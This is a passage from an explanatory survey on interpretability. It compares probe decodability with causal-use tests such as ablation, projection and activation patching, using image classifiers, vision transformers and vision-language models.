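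Information about the bird can decide the classification in some pictures even if the background outweighs it in others. Some waterbirds are easy to recognise and may contribute +3, which is enough to outweigh the land behind them. The Waterbirds network therefore does represent the bird by the use criterion. Its mistakes show that it gives the background too much weight, which often makes Waterbirds a good example of a bad readout. They don't show that the network ignores the bird, so Waterbirds is a poor example of unused information.

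Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, examined how such a mixture arises. They trained small networks on strings of binary digits with a "core" property that always gave the right label and a simpler "spurious" one that usually did. The hidden units divided into two groups, one for each property. Retraining the last layer helped mainly by shrinking the weights from the spurious group, which fits the additive scores that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

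The spurious property also remained decodable after a network had fully learned the core one, so a probe would have found it in a network that gave the right answers. But the last layer's weights for the spurious property stayed fairly stable, especially when the two properties had been strongly correlated. In those networks the spurious property still affected the scores, so the classifier was not ignoring it, even though the core property outweighed it.

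### Where the bird information came from

Waterbirds has too few images for a large network to learn much about birds from it. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer to a network trained only on ImageNet, to check how much that earlier training had contributed. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.7%, only about four points below that of the network also trained on Waterbirds. When they instead trained a network on Waterbirds from random weights, its worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and a new last layer raised this only to 53.9%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

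Most of the decodable bird information therefore came from pretraining. The network trained from random weights relied almost entirely on the background, and a probe could read little about the bird from its last layer's inputs. This did not hold for every task. When the task was to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs, a network trained from random weights went from 39.8% to 85.0% with a new last layer.

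Kirichenko and colleagues found better candidates for ignored information using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to classify, such as a coat or a dress, in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the correct label, but in one version of the training set the digit also matched the label every time. Networks trained on this version had a worst-group accuracy of 0% when the halves disagreed, yet a new last layer could tell coats from dresses with high accuracy.

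The next test used a network trained only to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1. With a new last layer as the probe, this network told coats from dresses with 92.1% accuracy, about as well as the network trained with the clothes in view. The probe's success on coats and dresses was therefore no evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing. Filters that respond to the strokes of digits also respond differently to coats and dresses. When the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, a new last layer was right 99% of the time on the network trained on both halves and 92.5% of the time on the digit-only network, so training on both halves had made those digits easier to tell apart.

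Hermann and Lampinen had argued that networks can suppress useful properties. Kirichenko and colleagues presented their findings as contrary evidence, but the two sets of results are compatible. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that suppression happens in some constructed cases, and in their own pictures a new last layer worked less well when the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck and the top half had always matched it in training. Which properties a network keeps depends on how reliable the easy cue is, how much harder the other cue is, and what the network had already learned.

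### Internal classifiers that are right when the answer is wrong

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) followed single images through a network. They attached six classifiers at points between about 15% and 90% of the way through the network's computation. Each one pooled a layer's activations and then applied a single linear layer, so it was close to a linear probe. In their main example, a VGG-16 classifier for the 200 categories of Tiny ImageNet, they froze the network before training these internal classifiers.

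The network's final answer was right on 59% of test images. On another 16%, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers was right. Kaya and colleagues say that in these cases further processing turned a correct prediction into a mistake.

That inference needs a baseline. Suppose a task has two categories and each of the six internal classifiers guesses by tossing a coin. All six are wrong with probability (1/2)⁶ = 1/64, so at least one is right on 63/64, or 98.4%, of images. The share is the same among images that the network gets wrong, even though none of the six classifiers uses any information from the network.

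With K categories and six independent uniform guesses, the probability is

1 − (1 − 1/K)⁶.

The table compares this with the results of Kaya and colleagues. Its last column is approximate because it is the share of images that only an internal classifier got right, divided by the average error rate of the four networks they tested.

| Dataset | Categories | At least one of six guesses is right | Errors on which an internal classifier was right |
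|---|---|---|---|
| Any two-way task | 2 | 98.4% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 46.9% | about half |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 5.9% | about two fifths |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 3.0% | about a third |

The result is close to what guessing would produce for CIFAR-10 and far above it for the other two datasets, but uniform guessing is too low a baseline when there are many categories. A classifier that confuses a banana with an ice cream is choosing among a few plausible candidates, not all 200 categories. If six classifiers guessed independently from a dozen plausible candidates that included the right one, at least one would be right 41% of the time, slightly more than the 39% in the VGG-16 example. Real internal classifiers are not independent, since they read successive stages of the same computation, so this calculation cannot replace a proper control. But it does show that we can't determine from the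 count alone how often the network reached the right answer and then changed it.

Benefiting from the correct internal answers requires picking them out without knowing the labels. In the same study, Kaya and colleagues tried stopping at the first internal classifier that was confident enough. This raised VGG-16's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet from 58.6% to at most 60.4%, while a perfect choice would have given 75%. When an internal classifier was right and the final answer was wrong, its average confidence in the right category was about 0.3, compared with about 0.6 for its other correct answers.

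Their study of a planted fault is much stronger evidence. They used a CIFAR-10 network that had been sabotaged during training so that a small white square in the corner of an image made it answer "dog". With the square present, the final answer was right on 12% of images, while the fourth internal classifier was right on 87%, the fifth on 76% and the sixth on 38%.

A single classifier with ten categories would not reach 87% by lucky guessing. The object's category was clearly decodable about 60% of the way through the network, on images that the network nearly always labeled "dog". Without the square, the network was right 92% of the time, so it normally used information about the object. The square seems to have overridden that information in the last part of the network, where the category also became harder to decode.

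Newer models show a similar pattern. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues found in 2026 that intermediate layers sometimes gave higher accuracy than the last one. Their comparison avoids the baseline problem because they measured each layer's accuracy over a whole dataset, rather than counting a success whenever any one of several probes was right.

### Category information that the output cannot use

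The clearest case of ignored information comes from an image classifier that Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues designed to make such information visible, described in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). Every step of the network can be run backwards, so the input picture can be recovered exactly from the last layer, which has as many numbers as the picture. The network uses only a small fraction of these numbers to classify the picture. For ImageNet's thousand categories, a thousand numbers serve as the category scores, and the rest have no effect on the answer.

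Let zₛ be the numbers that serve as scores and zₙ the remaining ones. Since the network loses nothing, the two together carry all the information about the category y that the picture x contains:

I(y; x) = I(y; zₛ) + I(y; zₙ | zₛ).

The last term is the information zₙ adds about the category once zₛ is known. Ordinary training raises the first term. It doesn't detect a second copy of the same information in zₙ, because a copy adds nothing to the last term.

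Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on zₙ alone, and it identified the category better than the network's own scores did. The network's reversibility guarantees that the last layer contains information about the category, as the pixels do, but not that a classifier can learn to extract it from the part that the output doesn't use.

They then combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards to find the picture that produces this combination. The new picture looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same probability for every category as the first. On ImageNet, they could combine almost any visible content with almost any set of scores this way. By the definition above, the network ignored zₙ completely.

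The reversible design does not seem to be the cause. The network was a fairly ordinary classifier in other respects, with an error rate of 29.5% on ImageNet, between those of VGG-19 and ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced similar pictures for a standard ResNet-152 by adjusting one picture until its scores approximately matched those of another. The ResNet-152 result shows only that the scores leave out much of what people see, whereas the reversible design also makes it possible to locate the missing information in a particular layer.

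They also changed the training to penalise the network whenever a classifier could read the category from zₙ. After this, a classifier on zₙ did poorly, and combining the scores of one handwritten digit with the zₙ of another changed only the digit's style. Forcing the category information out of zₙ also made the network rely more on the digit itself. In one test, a single extra pixel gave away the digit in every training image but was missing from the test images. The reversible network's error on those test images was 57.1% after ordinary training and 34.7% after the new training.

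The result meets the informational criterion but fails the use criterion at the same layer, so it is a counterexample to inferring use from decodability. But it applies only to the numbers in zₙ at the last layer. Earlier layers mix what later becomes zₛ and zₙ, and the network as a whole does use information about the category. Anyone who claims that a network ignores some information therefore has to specify where in the network that information is.

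### What further evidence a probe needs

A probe's score depends partly on how the probe is trained. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) fitted linear probes for bird type to the frozen features of an ImageNet ResNet-50. A probe trained on the ordinary Waterbirds training set had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Probes trained on sets of about the same size, but with land and water backgrounds equally common, averaged 82.9%. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with the same kind of features, using fewer images but balancing all four groups and penalising large weights.

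The first probe had learned the same shortcut as a Waterbirds classifier. A researcher who used only that probe might have concluded that the features held little accessible information about the bird, and might have taken the probe's agreement with the classifier's mistakes as support for that conclusion. Balancing the images avoids this error only if the researcher already knows which cue is misleading.

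Darbinyan and colleagues also tried to separate information about the bird from information about the background by keeping only the units that responded mainly to the bird. With 100 such units, a probe trained on the ordinary images reached 67.7%. A learned linear transformation that separated bird from background did better, at 78.7%. Probes could read both kinds of information from the same layer, but many units carried a mixture of the two, so a good probe for the bird did not identify a set of units that could be called the bird representation.

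Most of the evidence in these studies about whether a network used object information came from sources other than the probe, since retraining a last layer does not provide such evidence. The grey backgrounds and the additive scores showed that birds affected the Waterbirds network's output. The reversible network was designed so that zₙ could not affect its output.

Changing the picture alters the activations in every layer at once, so it can't show which layer's information the answer depends on. To find that out, a researcher has to intervene inside the network, on one layer at a time. Changing the picture can also introduce a new cue. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that blacking out the top half of their two-part pictures does not make that half neutral, because a black square looks more like a 1, which has fewer white pixels than a 0.

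## Intervention studies that remove or replace what a layer carries

An intervention changes one layer's activations and lets the later layers run as usual, so any difference in the network's scores comes from that change. Researchers set units to zero, remove the direction a probe reads, or copy in activations from another picture.

### Three ways to change a layer

In an ablation test, the researcher runs each picture through the network twice, once normally and once with the chosen units set to zero, and compares the scores. Almost any damage to a network lowers its performance a little, so a good test also ablates the same number of randomly chosen units for comparison.

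Information about an object often spreads over many units, each of which carries other information too. Projection therefore removes a direction in activation space instead of whole units. If a linear probe that tells two categories apart has the list of weights w, projection replaces the activations h with h′ = Ph, where

P = I − ww^T/‖w‖².

Projection removes the part of a layer's activation vector h that lies along the probe's weight vector w, giving h′ = (I − ww^T/‖w‖²)h, where I is the identity matrix. For example, if w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), the probe's weighted sum w·h is 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so projection subtracts 10/25 of w, or (1.2, 1.6), and leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The weighted sum is now 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.6 = 0. Projection makes this sum 0 for every picture, so the probe gives every picture the same answer, but the part of h at right angles to w doesn't change. The researcher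 then runs the remaining layers on h′ and compares the result with the effect of removing a random direction.

Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it, and takes three runs. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates them with a language model. The first run completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the second completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt with the activations at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", the copied activations were enough to cause that shift. With an image classifier, the researcher might copy activations from a picture of an apple into a run on a picture of a pear and check whether the answer becomes "apple". Similar swaps in vision-language models are called interchange tests.

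### A cue that moves the score but not the label

The result of any of these tests depends on how much the output has to change before we say that the network uses the information. Let us give the two-unit fruit network the readout

0.2·h1 + 2·h2,

so that the fruit counts for a tenth as much as the background. A probe that reads only h1 has w = (1, 0), and P then sets h1 to zero and leaves h2 alone.

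| Image | Score before | Score after projection | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, orchard | 2.2 | 2 | apple | apple |
| Apple, kitchen | −1.8 | −2 | pear | pear |
| Pear, orchard | 1.8 | 2 | apple | apple |
| Pear, kitchen | −2.2 | −2 | pear | pear |

All the scores change, but the labels stay the same. Patching gives the same result. Copying h1 from a run on an apple in a kitchen into a run on a pear in a kitchen raises the score from −2.2 to −1.8, but the network still outputs "pear".

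| Standard of use | Effect of removing h1 | Does the network use the fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| The scores change | Every score moves by 0.2 | yes |
| A label changes on these four kinds of image | None does | no |
| Accuracy changes | It stays at 95% in training and 50% on the balanced set | no |
| The average logarithmic loss changes | It rises from 0.28 to 0.33 bits on the training images | yes |
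| A label could change on some other image | It can if h2 lies between −0.1 and 0.1 | yes |

The loss treats the score as the logarithm of the odds of "apple". Harding's condition is that removing the information should make the output worse. Whether the layer meets this condition depends on whether "worse" means more wrong labels or less accurate probabilities.

The change in the scores shows that this network uses the fruit information, but other information outweighs it. A shift of 0.2 does little to explain why the network called a particular apple in a kitchen a pear, so a study should report both how far the scores moved and on which images the label would change.

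### Removing groups of units from four classifiers

Ablation studies had found that removing the units most selective for a category often did little harm, even though probes could read the category well from those units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) looked for the units that did matter in four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). They tested AlexNet on 50 categories and the others on 8.

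For each category, such as the junco (a small bird), they measured each unit's selectivity and activity. Selectivity was the unit's average activation for juncos minus its average for other images, and activity was its average for all images. They split each layer's units into four equal bands by selectivity, then split each band into four equal groups by activity, which gave 16 groups. They fitted a linear probe to each group, then set the whole group to zero and counted how many places the correct category fell in the network's ranking.

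Probes did best on groups at both ends of the selectivity scale, those whose units responded much more or much less to juncos than to other things. Ablation did the most damage when it removed the group that was both most selective for the category and most active. In AlexNet's third convolutional layer, removing this group for bookcases lowered the correct category's rank by nearly 300 places, whereas removing any one group for juncos lowered it by no more than 60. Removing the units that responded to everything except the category did not affect recognition of that category. The contrast was sharpest in AlexNet and VGG16, while in ResNet101 and MobileNetV2 other groups mattered as well.

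Part of this mismatch probably comes from using zero as the replacement value. A unit that responds to everything except juncos is already nearly silent when the picture shows a junco, so setting it to zero barely changes it. The network could still depend on that silence if activity in the unit would lower the score for "junco". To find out, a researcher would have to raise the unit to the value it takes for other pictures. Setting units to zero also changes a very active unit more than a quiet one, so the test favours active groups.

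Hayne and colleagues ablated groups of units, each one sixteenth of a layer, and left the rest of the layer in place. Their results show that a probe can succeed on units that the network can do without, which is a good reason not to use probe accuracy to identify the important units. The results don't show that any layer's category information as a whole goes unused. In AlexNet each layer feeds only the next, so category information must pass through every layer to reach the output.

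### Removing the direction a probe reads

In the fruit network we knew that the fruit lay exactly along h1. A real probe has to learn its direction from examples, and a cue that usually accompanies the object can shift that direction. On the training images, where 95% of the backgrounds match the fruit, a probe with a penalty on large weights will put some weight on the background too. Suppose it learns w = (2, 1), which still classifies all four kinds of image correctly. The original network's readout, 0·h1 + 2·h2, ignores the fruit, but projecting out w moves an apple in an orchard from (1, 1) to (−0.2, 0.4) and lowers its score from 2 to 0.8.

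The score fell only because the projection removed part of the background, but a researcher might conclude that the network uses the fruit. Harding's requirement that an intervention leave other properties unchanged rules out this case, if the researcher thinks to check the background. Fitting the probe on balanced images would also avoid the problem.

Researchers also have to measure an intervention's effect on the network rather than on the probe. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) studied ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. The network cuts each picture into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention lets each token take in information from the others. Sanghavi trained linear probes to estimate the distance to the surface in a patch from that patch's token. Projecting out the probe's direction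 at the fifth layer raised the average error from about 0.9 metres to 2.3 metres, while removing random directions left it almost unchanged.

Both results follow largely from the algebra. Projection sets the probe's weighted sum to zero, so the probe gives the same distance for every patch. A random direction in a space of 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to w, so removing it hardly affects the probe. The experiment would come out the same way even if the network ignored distance entirely. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows the direction matters to the probe, and that testing whether the network uses it would require looking at the network's classification scores.

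*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a test outside vision, on the predictions of a network that processed strings of brackets. A probe's estimates of how deeply the brackets were nested had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the directions that the probe used did not reduce the network's accuracy on harder strings, which the paper interprets as evidence that the network encodes depth but doesn't use it. However, the probe did very badly on strings unlike those it was trained on, so the directions may not have carried depth on the harder strings. In that case, removing them could not show whether the network uses depth on those strings.

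### Swapping tokens in a network that counts

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and patching layer by layer in the same network. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32, a 12-layer vision transformer, to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a blank background. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, so every patch was either full or empty. The network counted perfectly on both training and test images. It produces its answer from the CLS token, which belongs to no patch and collects information from across the image.

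They patched tokens between the two images in each of 20 pairs. In one pair, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. Copying the rectangle's tokens into the empty place in the second image changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only when done in the early layers. We would expect this if those layers process each patch mostly by itself.

In the middle layers, copying the square's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square was in the same place in both images. The opposite swap changed the answer from 2 to 1. The square's token must therefore have carried something about the rest of the picture, yet probes on object tokens in these layers recovered the total count only poorly.

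In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token with more than 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching it changed the answer only in the final layers.

Patching the object tokens at the output of the last layer can't change the answer, because the network reads its answer from the CLS token and no attention step remains to carry anything there from the object tokens. The count in those tokens is like the part of the last layer in Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network that the output doesn't use. One or two layers earlier, attention could still have moved the count to CLS, so the lack of an effect there is a real finding. In one example with four shapes, patching the rectangle changed the answer at layers 6 to 8 but not at layers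 9 to 11 (counting from 0).

Huang and Chang suggest that attention in the middle layers reads from the object tokens while still writing new information into CLS, which would explain why patching CLS has no effect there. They call this account preliminary, but their other examples support the idea that the middle-layer tokens carry only a rough count. When the source image had three shapes and the target had only the rectangle, patching in the rectangle's tokens raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3.

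These experiments are good evidence that a probe can read information the network doesn't use, and that tokens with a poor probe score can still affect the answer. But they tested counting, which requires the network to combine information from the whole picture, while a single patch may be enough to identify an object. The pictures were also far simpler than photographs. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites similar mismatches between decodability and use in language models, including a case where researchers could change a model's behaviour towards a user only by intervening after the layer where probes read the user's attributes best.

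### Object binding

Decoding and use seem to agree in a study of object binding, which means grouping the parts of a picture that belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to tell from two patches' tokens, x and y, whether the patches showed the same object. The most accurate was a quadratic probe, which computes

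σ(x^T W₁^T W₂ y + b),

where σ turns the result into a probability. It multiplies numbers from one token by numbers from the other, which no weighted sum can do. Attention also compares tokens by multiplication, so the network's next layer could use information in this form. This is a case where a linear probe would have been too strict a test of usability.

On DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled pictures, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different objects". On MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the same kind of probe reached 76.3%. Whether a vision transformer carries this information therefore depends heavily on how it learned, not just on its design.

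Li and colleagues then used the probe to extract a "binding" part from each token at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, and shuffled these parts among the picture's patches. They measured how well the result supported segmentation, which means marking which pixels belong to which object or category. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover together. They also shifted each patch's binding part to the average for its object, using outlines drawn by people.

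| Measure | Unchanged | Binding parts shuffled | True object average inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap for individual objects | 35.14% | 28.19% | 37.02% |
| Overlap for categories | 44.14% | 39.20% | 43.59% |
| DINO training loss (lower is better) | 0.6182 | 0.6749 | – |

False binding information made individual objects harder to separate, and true information made them slightly easier to separate, which is consistent with the probe's finding that this part of the token carries binding information. For categories, true information helped a little at half strength (44.91%) but not at full strength. However, Li and colleagues trained new segmentation readouts for these tests, so the overlaps show what a new readout can do with the altered tokens and are evidence for the usability criterion more than the use criterion.

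The training loss is better evidence of use because it measures how well the network does the task it was trained on, producing matching outputs for different views of the same picture. The loss rose by about 9%, though some of that could come from the disturbance itself. Shuffling an equally large but randomly chosen part of each token would show how much. Li and colleagues also found a modest correlation (0.16 to 0.20) between the probe's output and how strongly the middle layers' attention linked two patches. They say they have not established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

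It is also unclear whether the probe detects objects as such. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) applied the same kind of probe to a later model, DINOv3, and found that it linked two patches of one object less often the further apart they were. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the average probability it gave fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than fifteen patches apart. The probe also wrongly joined different objects more often if they shared a category, by 12 to 13 percentage points in a second dataset. The part that Li and colleagues shuffled may therefore have contained a mixture of information about closeness, category and true object membership, and the rise in loss doesn't show which of these the network used.

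### Face units in a multimodal model

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test on object category in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*. They further trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a model that accepts pictures, sound and text, so that units with similar responses lay close together on a simulated sheet of cortex. Clusters of units that responded most strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or objects appeared in the part of the model that processes pictures.

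When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in a model, its ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, but it still recognised most bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for one of the other categories left face identification nearly intact. The researchers also pushed face-selective units towards the values they take for faces. When they did this to 15% of these units, the model reported a face in nearly every picture, whatever the picture showed. The same procedure had much weaker effects for the other three categories.

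For faces this is strong evidence of use, because the model's answers changed in the way the content predicts. General damage would have impaired other categories too, and would hardly have made the model report faces everywhere. Hayne and colleagues could remove many selective groups without much harm, but AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed units across all 32 layers of the model's picture-processing part, so fewer intact copies of the information could remain. Because they suppressed units in all the layers together, the result doesn't show that any particular layer's face information was necessary. They also chose units by selectivity rather than with a probe, and their model had special training. An ordinary classifier may not keep its face information in units that a researcher can remove so cleanly.

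### How an intervention can miss real use

*PatchLens* tells its readers that an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. It may also have been in two places. Suppose that the fruit network has a second copy of h1, called h3, and computes

3·h1 + 3·h3 + 2·h2.

An apple in a kitchen scores 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. Removing either h1 or h3 lowers the score to 1, so the network still answers "apple". Removing both lowers it to −2, and the answer becomes "pear". A researcher who ablated one unit at a time and looked only at the labels would conclude that the network uses neither unit, though it needs at least one of them to answer "apple".

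Copies like these seem to be common in vision transformers. In *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders*, Khajuria, Dias and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on photographs that contained pairs of objects, such as a cat and a chair. Probes on one object's tokens could identify the other object far better than chance, even though the researchers had balanced the images so that neither object predicted the other. They did not remove or replace these copies, so their results show that the information spreads between tokens but not whether the networks use it.

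Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured how such spreading affects a patching test. They used a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on UrbanCars, a similar set of car pictures with misleading backgrounds and objects. For each picture x they made a matched version x′ without the misleading cue, usually the background. They then ran the network on x but replaced the activations at the cue's location in one layer with those from x′. If z is the score for the network's original answer, the share of the cue's effect that this undoes is

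W = (z(x) − z(patched)) / (z(x) − z(x′)).

Suppose the score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it. A patch that lowers the score to 2.3 gives W = 0.9, and one that lowers it only to 4.7 gives W = 0.1.

W was high in early layers. In 86% to 93% of the cases, depending on the network and dataset, it later fell to a low level and stayed there, typically starting between 57% and 66% of the way through the network. Wang and Lu included only pictures in which removing the cue from the input lowered the score, so the cue still mattered after W fell. Its influence had spread to other locations, which the patch did not reach. Wang and Lu therefore conclude only that changing the original location is no longer enough to undo the effect.

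Patching the CLS token alone was enough to change the answer in the final layers, so the same explanation is unlikely to account for Huang and Chang's finding about object tokens there. The count was also decodable from background tokens in those layers, but any copies in other tokens did not prevent the answer from changing. A null result for one location is much more convincing when the researcher can also show that patching another location has an effect.

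Later layers can also overwrite a patch. Sanghavi took pairs of pictures with very different distances, swapped only the part of each token along the probe's direction, and measured how much of the swap's effect showed up in the probes at later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at the next layer and 18% at the last. After a swap at layer 1, only 12% remained one layer later. Sanghavi concludes that each layer partly recomputes distance using the rest of the token. But each layer has its own probe, so the change might still be present in a direction that the later probe doesn't read. In either case, a patch that fades before it reaches the output can't show whether the network uses the information when it arrives normally.

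### Effects that come from unnatural activations

An intervention can also change the output without removing any information about the object. Suppose that a fruit network has a unit h4 that equals 5 for every picture, and computes

2·h2 + h4 − 5.

The unit h4 is always 5, so it carries no information. Setting it to zero still lowers every score by 5, and the network then classifies every fruit as a pear. Setting it to its average value changes nothing, which is correct because there was no information to remove. Setting a unit to zero is harmless only if zero is a normal input for the later layers.

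Replacing activations with values from a matched picture reduces this problem, which is why Wang and Lu preferred it to zeros or random noise. The problem remains, though, because a patched layer combines parts of two runs and may contain a combination that no single picture would produce. If the later layers respond to the mismatch, the scores will change for reasons unrelated to the object. Disruption is a less likely explanation when the answer changes in the way we would expect from the content, as it did for the face units.

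## Object information in vision-language models and its effect on their answers

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in words. The open models that researchers usually study have three parts. A vision encoder, typically a vision transformer, turns the picture into tokens, one for each patch. A connecting module, often called a projector, converts these tokens into input for a language model. The language model processes them together with the question's tokens and computes a probability for every possible next word.

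The language model receives the picture only through the encoder and the module that connects them, so it is the consumer of the encoder's output. Millikan required a sign's producer and consumer to have evolved together, but the encoder and the language model may have very little shared history. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) studied models built by freezing a finished encoder and a finished language model and training only the module between them. Inside the language model, information about the picture also has to move from the picture's tokens to the text's tokens. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) found that the tokens of a request such as "describe the image" come to store information about the whole picture.

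### Following a dog's breed through the model

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, fitted linear probes to the outputs of each model's encoder, connecting module and language model. Each probe received the average of all the tokens in one output, and shuffled labels served as a control. They also asked the models to choose the object's name from a list.

| Model and task | Probe on encoder | Probe on connecting module | Probe on language model's output | Model's own answer |
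|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, everyday objects | 96.8% | 95.8% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, dog breeds | 91.9% | 88.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, dog breeds | 91.0% | 86.9% | 51.3% | 49.4% |
| InstructBLIP, everyday objects | 98.0% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 70.0% |
| InstructBLIP, bird species | 92.2% | 94.0% | 60.7% | 13.0% |

LLaVA-1.5's answers were nearly as accurate as the probes for everyday objects, but for dog breeds the encoder probe was right more than four times as often as the model. The breed was easy to decode from the tokens entering the language model but hard to decode from those leaving it. This differs from Jacobsen and colleagues' reversible network, where accurate information about the category remained in the last layer but had no effect on the answer.

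InstructBLIP comes closer to that case. A probe on its final output identified 60.7% of the birds, while the model named only 13.0%. Chandhok and colleagues interpret a similar gap for everyday objects as showing that the model captured the answer but could not verbalise it. However, the InstructBLIP probe read an average over all the output tokens, and a language model produces its next word from the last one. Information about the species may have been in tokens that could no longer affect the answer, like the count in Huang and Chang's object tokens.

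Models with a larger language model named more breeds correctly. LLaVA-NeXT named 31.0% of the breeds with 7 billion parameters and 49.4% with 34 billion, though the accuracy of the encoder probes differed by less than one percentage point. An earlier study, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), found the same kind of loss with simple shapes. Linear probes could detect whether two circles overlapped both before and after the connecting module, but the models often answered wrongly.

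### Comparing models with their own encoders

Fu and colleagues chose tasks that require looking at the picture but need little outside knowledge. In one, a dot marks part of an object in a reference picture, such as an animal's left leg, and the model must choose which of four lettered dots on a second picture marks the matching part. In another, the model sees three or four pictures and must find the one that shows a different object.

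To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared its tokens directly. The similarity of two tokens x and y was the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(x, y) = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖).

For the matching task, they chose the lettered dot whose patch was most similar to the patch under the reference dot. For the odd-one-out task, they chose the picture with the lowest average similarity to the others. They also repeated the tests on the full model with a blank picture. The results for models built on the DINOv2 encoder include a third task, judging which of two objects is closer to the camera:

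| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model with a blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching object parts | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Finding the different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
| Judging which object is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |

On the two object tasks, the full model did little or no better with the picture than without it. The information was still present after the connecting module. On the four tasks where Fu and colleagues tried it, the same similarity method still worked on tokens from most layers of the language model, although accuracy on some tasks fell sharply at the last layer.

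The models also chose each letter about as often with a blank picture as with a real one, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that the models ignore images. Similar overall frequencies don't quite show this, because a model could choose "A" for 60% of questions in both conditions but change which questions those were depending on the picture. We would need to compare the model's answers to each question with the real and blank pictures.

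The researchers also help the encoder by supplying the positions of the dots and a rule for comparing them, whereas the model has to find the dots, read their letters and work out from the question what counts as a match. Part of the gap may come from these extra steps rather than from a failure to use information about the objects.

### Has the probe had an extra lesson?

A probe for dog breeds is trained on many labelled examples before it is tested, while the model has only the question and whatever its own training covered. The gap in accuracy between them may therefore show only that the probe was trained on breed names the model never learned, much as a person with perfect eyesight can't name a basenji if they have never heard of one.

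This explanation fits the dog breeds well. Chandhok and colleagues found that only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples used to train LLaVA to follow instructions about pictures, or 0.17%, concerned dog breeds. They cite evidence that language models already learn a good deal about such fine categories from text. They conjecture that the joint training contained too few examples to connect the encoder's tokens with that knowledge.

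It fits Fu and colleagues' results less well, because five of their six encoder tests involved no training. The sixth, on which object is closer, used a readout trained to estimate distance. They also tested whether the full models could improve by adding up to ten trainable vectors to the input and fitting them on 1,000 example questions from the task, with everything else frozen. Accuracy rose only slightly. Training the language model's own weights usually helped more than training the encoder or the connecting module, which suggests that the fault lay mainly in the language model and that training could reduce it.

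Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, found that the deeper layers of several models attend to the relevant part of the picture even when the answer is wrong. Using this attention to mask the picture and highlight that part improved accuracy in four families of models without further training. The models must therefore already have been able to use some of the information that they had failed to use.

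The objection matters more for the usability criterion than for the use criterion. If the language model has never learned what the encoder's tokens for a basenji indicate, its answers do not rely on the breed, so the use criterion is not met, whatever the reason. Whether the language model could use the breed depends on whether we allow it further training. If we do, almost anything a linear probe can decode will count as usable, since fitting a probe is a form of further training. A fair comparison would give the model the same labelled examples as the probe and then test both on new pictures.

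### Three-legged ostriches

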